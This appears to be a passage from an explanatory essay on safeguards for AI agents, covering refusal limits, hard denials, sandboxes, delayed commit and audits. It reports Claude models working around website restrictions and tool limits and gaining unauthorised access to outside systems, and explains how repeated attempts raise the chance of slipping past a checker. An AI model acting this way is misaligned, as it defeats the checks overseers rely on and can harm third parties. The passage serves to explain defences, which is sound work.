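A refusal is more useful if it suggests what to do instead. AgentTrust has 37 rules for this. If an agent tries to let every user of a computer modify a file, for example, the tool suggests a setting that lets only the owner modify it. The suggestions never change the verdict, so a poor one can't by itself let a dangerous action through.

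Both companies limit how often an agent can try again. Auto mode turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex ends its current turn after three refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews. False alarms alone would rarely trigger these limits if they were spread evenly. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions before 20 were refused by mistake.

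The limits matter because each new attempt gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If a checker misses 17% of harmful attempts and its errors are independent, an agent that makes three attempts has a 43% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83³). The chance is lower if the checker recognises that the attempts have the same purpose. OpenAI therefore tells Codex not to pursue the same result indirectly after a refusal.

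Agents sometimes work around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude reached data that a website had restricted, or got around the limits of its own web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal impact. The restrictions came from websites and tools, and an agent might respond better to a refusal that comes with an explanation, but the cases show that an agent may treat a barrier as a problem to solve. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by containing the agents, cutting off web access in all its internal tests.

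For some actions, a refusal should be final. Auto mode has a category of hard denials, which covers sending code or secrets outside the organisation, and the classifier is not supposed to approve these even if the user asks. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier therefore doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. Hard denials suit actions that are rarely legitimate and easy to identify, because the user can't get a false alarm overturned within auto mode. In Codex, by contrast, a user can approve one retry of a denied action, and the reviewer considers that approval but may still refuse.

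### Limiting or undoing the damage

A sandbox makes many decisions unnecessary because the actions inside it can't reach anything important. OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox's boundary before making the reviewer more lenient. They might let the agent write to one scratch folder or run one specific testing command. But Anthropic points out that each new capability needs configuring and that network access breaks the isolation.

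A sandbox also fails if someone misconfigures it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is reasonable in a test, where the lost work matters little, but a false alarm during a long job for a customer would lose valuable work.

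If an action is safe as long as someone can undo it, a system can prepare to reverse it before it runs. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because users can review the edits through version control, which records earlier versions. Before a command runs, auto mode also shows the classifier which unsaved changes the command would destroy. A system could copy each of the thirty old branches and then delete them without asking anybody, and the deletion would no longer deserve a 3 for reversibility. Copies don't help with a leaked password or a sent email, and they help with deleted data only if someone notices the loss before the copy expires.

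Delayed commit means an action waits for a fixed period and then takes effect unless someone cancels it. An email might wait fifteen minutes, or a deleted folder might stay in the trash for a week. Unlike an escalated action, a delayed one runs even if nobody examines it. Delayed commit therefore suits actions that aren't risky enough to justify a review, as long as somebody is likely to notice a mistake such as a message to the wrong customer. It doesn't suit urgent actions, or agents that work overnight with nobody watching.

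### Checking a sample afterwards

An operator can let actions run and audit some of them later. Audits don't delay the agent, and auditors can take as long as they need on each case. They can also examine refused actions, which shows how many refusals were mistaken.

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare harm. In the everyday example, auto mode misses about 1.7 harmful actions a day among roughly 10,000. An auditor who examined 100 random permitted actions a day would find one about every two months. If the auditor instead drew those 100 from the roughly 810 actions a day that the fast filter flagged and the reasoning stage cleared, they would find one about every eight days, because at the measured rates about one of the 810 is harmful. Some random sampling would still be necessary, because the other misses never triggered the filter.

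Automatic checks can also search all the records. After the security incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents and no others as serious. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. That incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find the overlooked transcripts until August.
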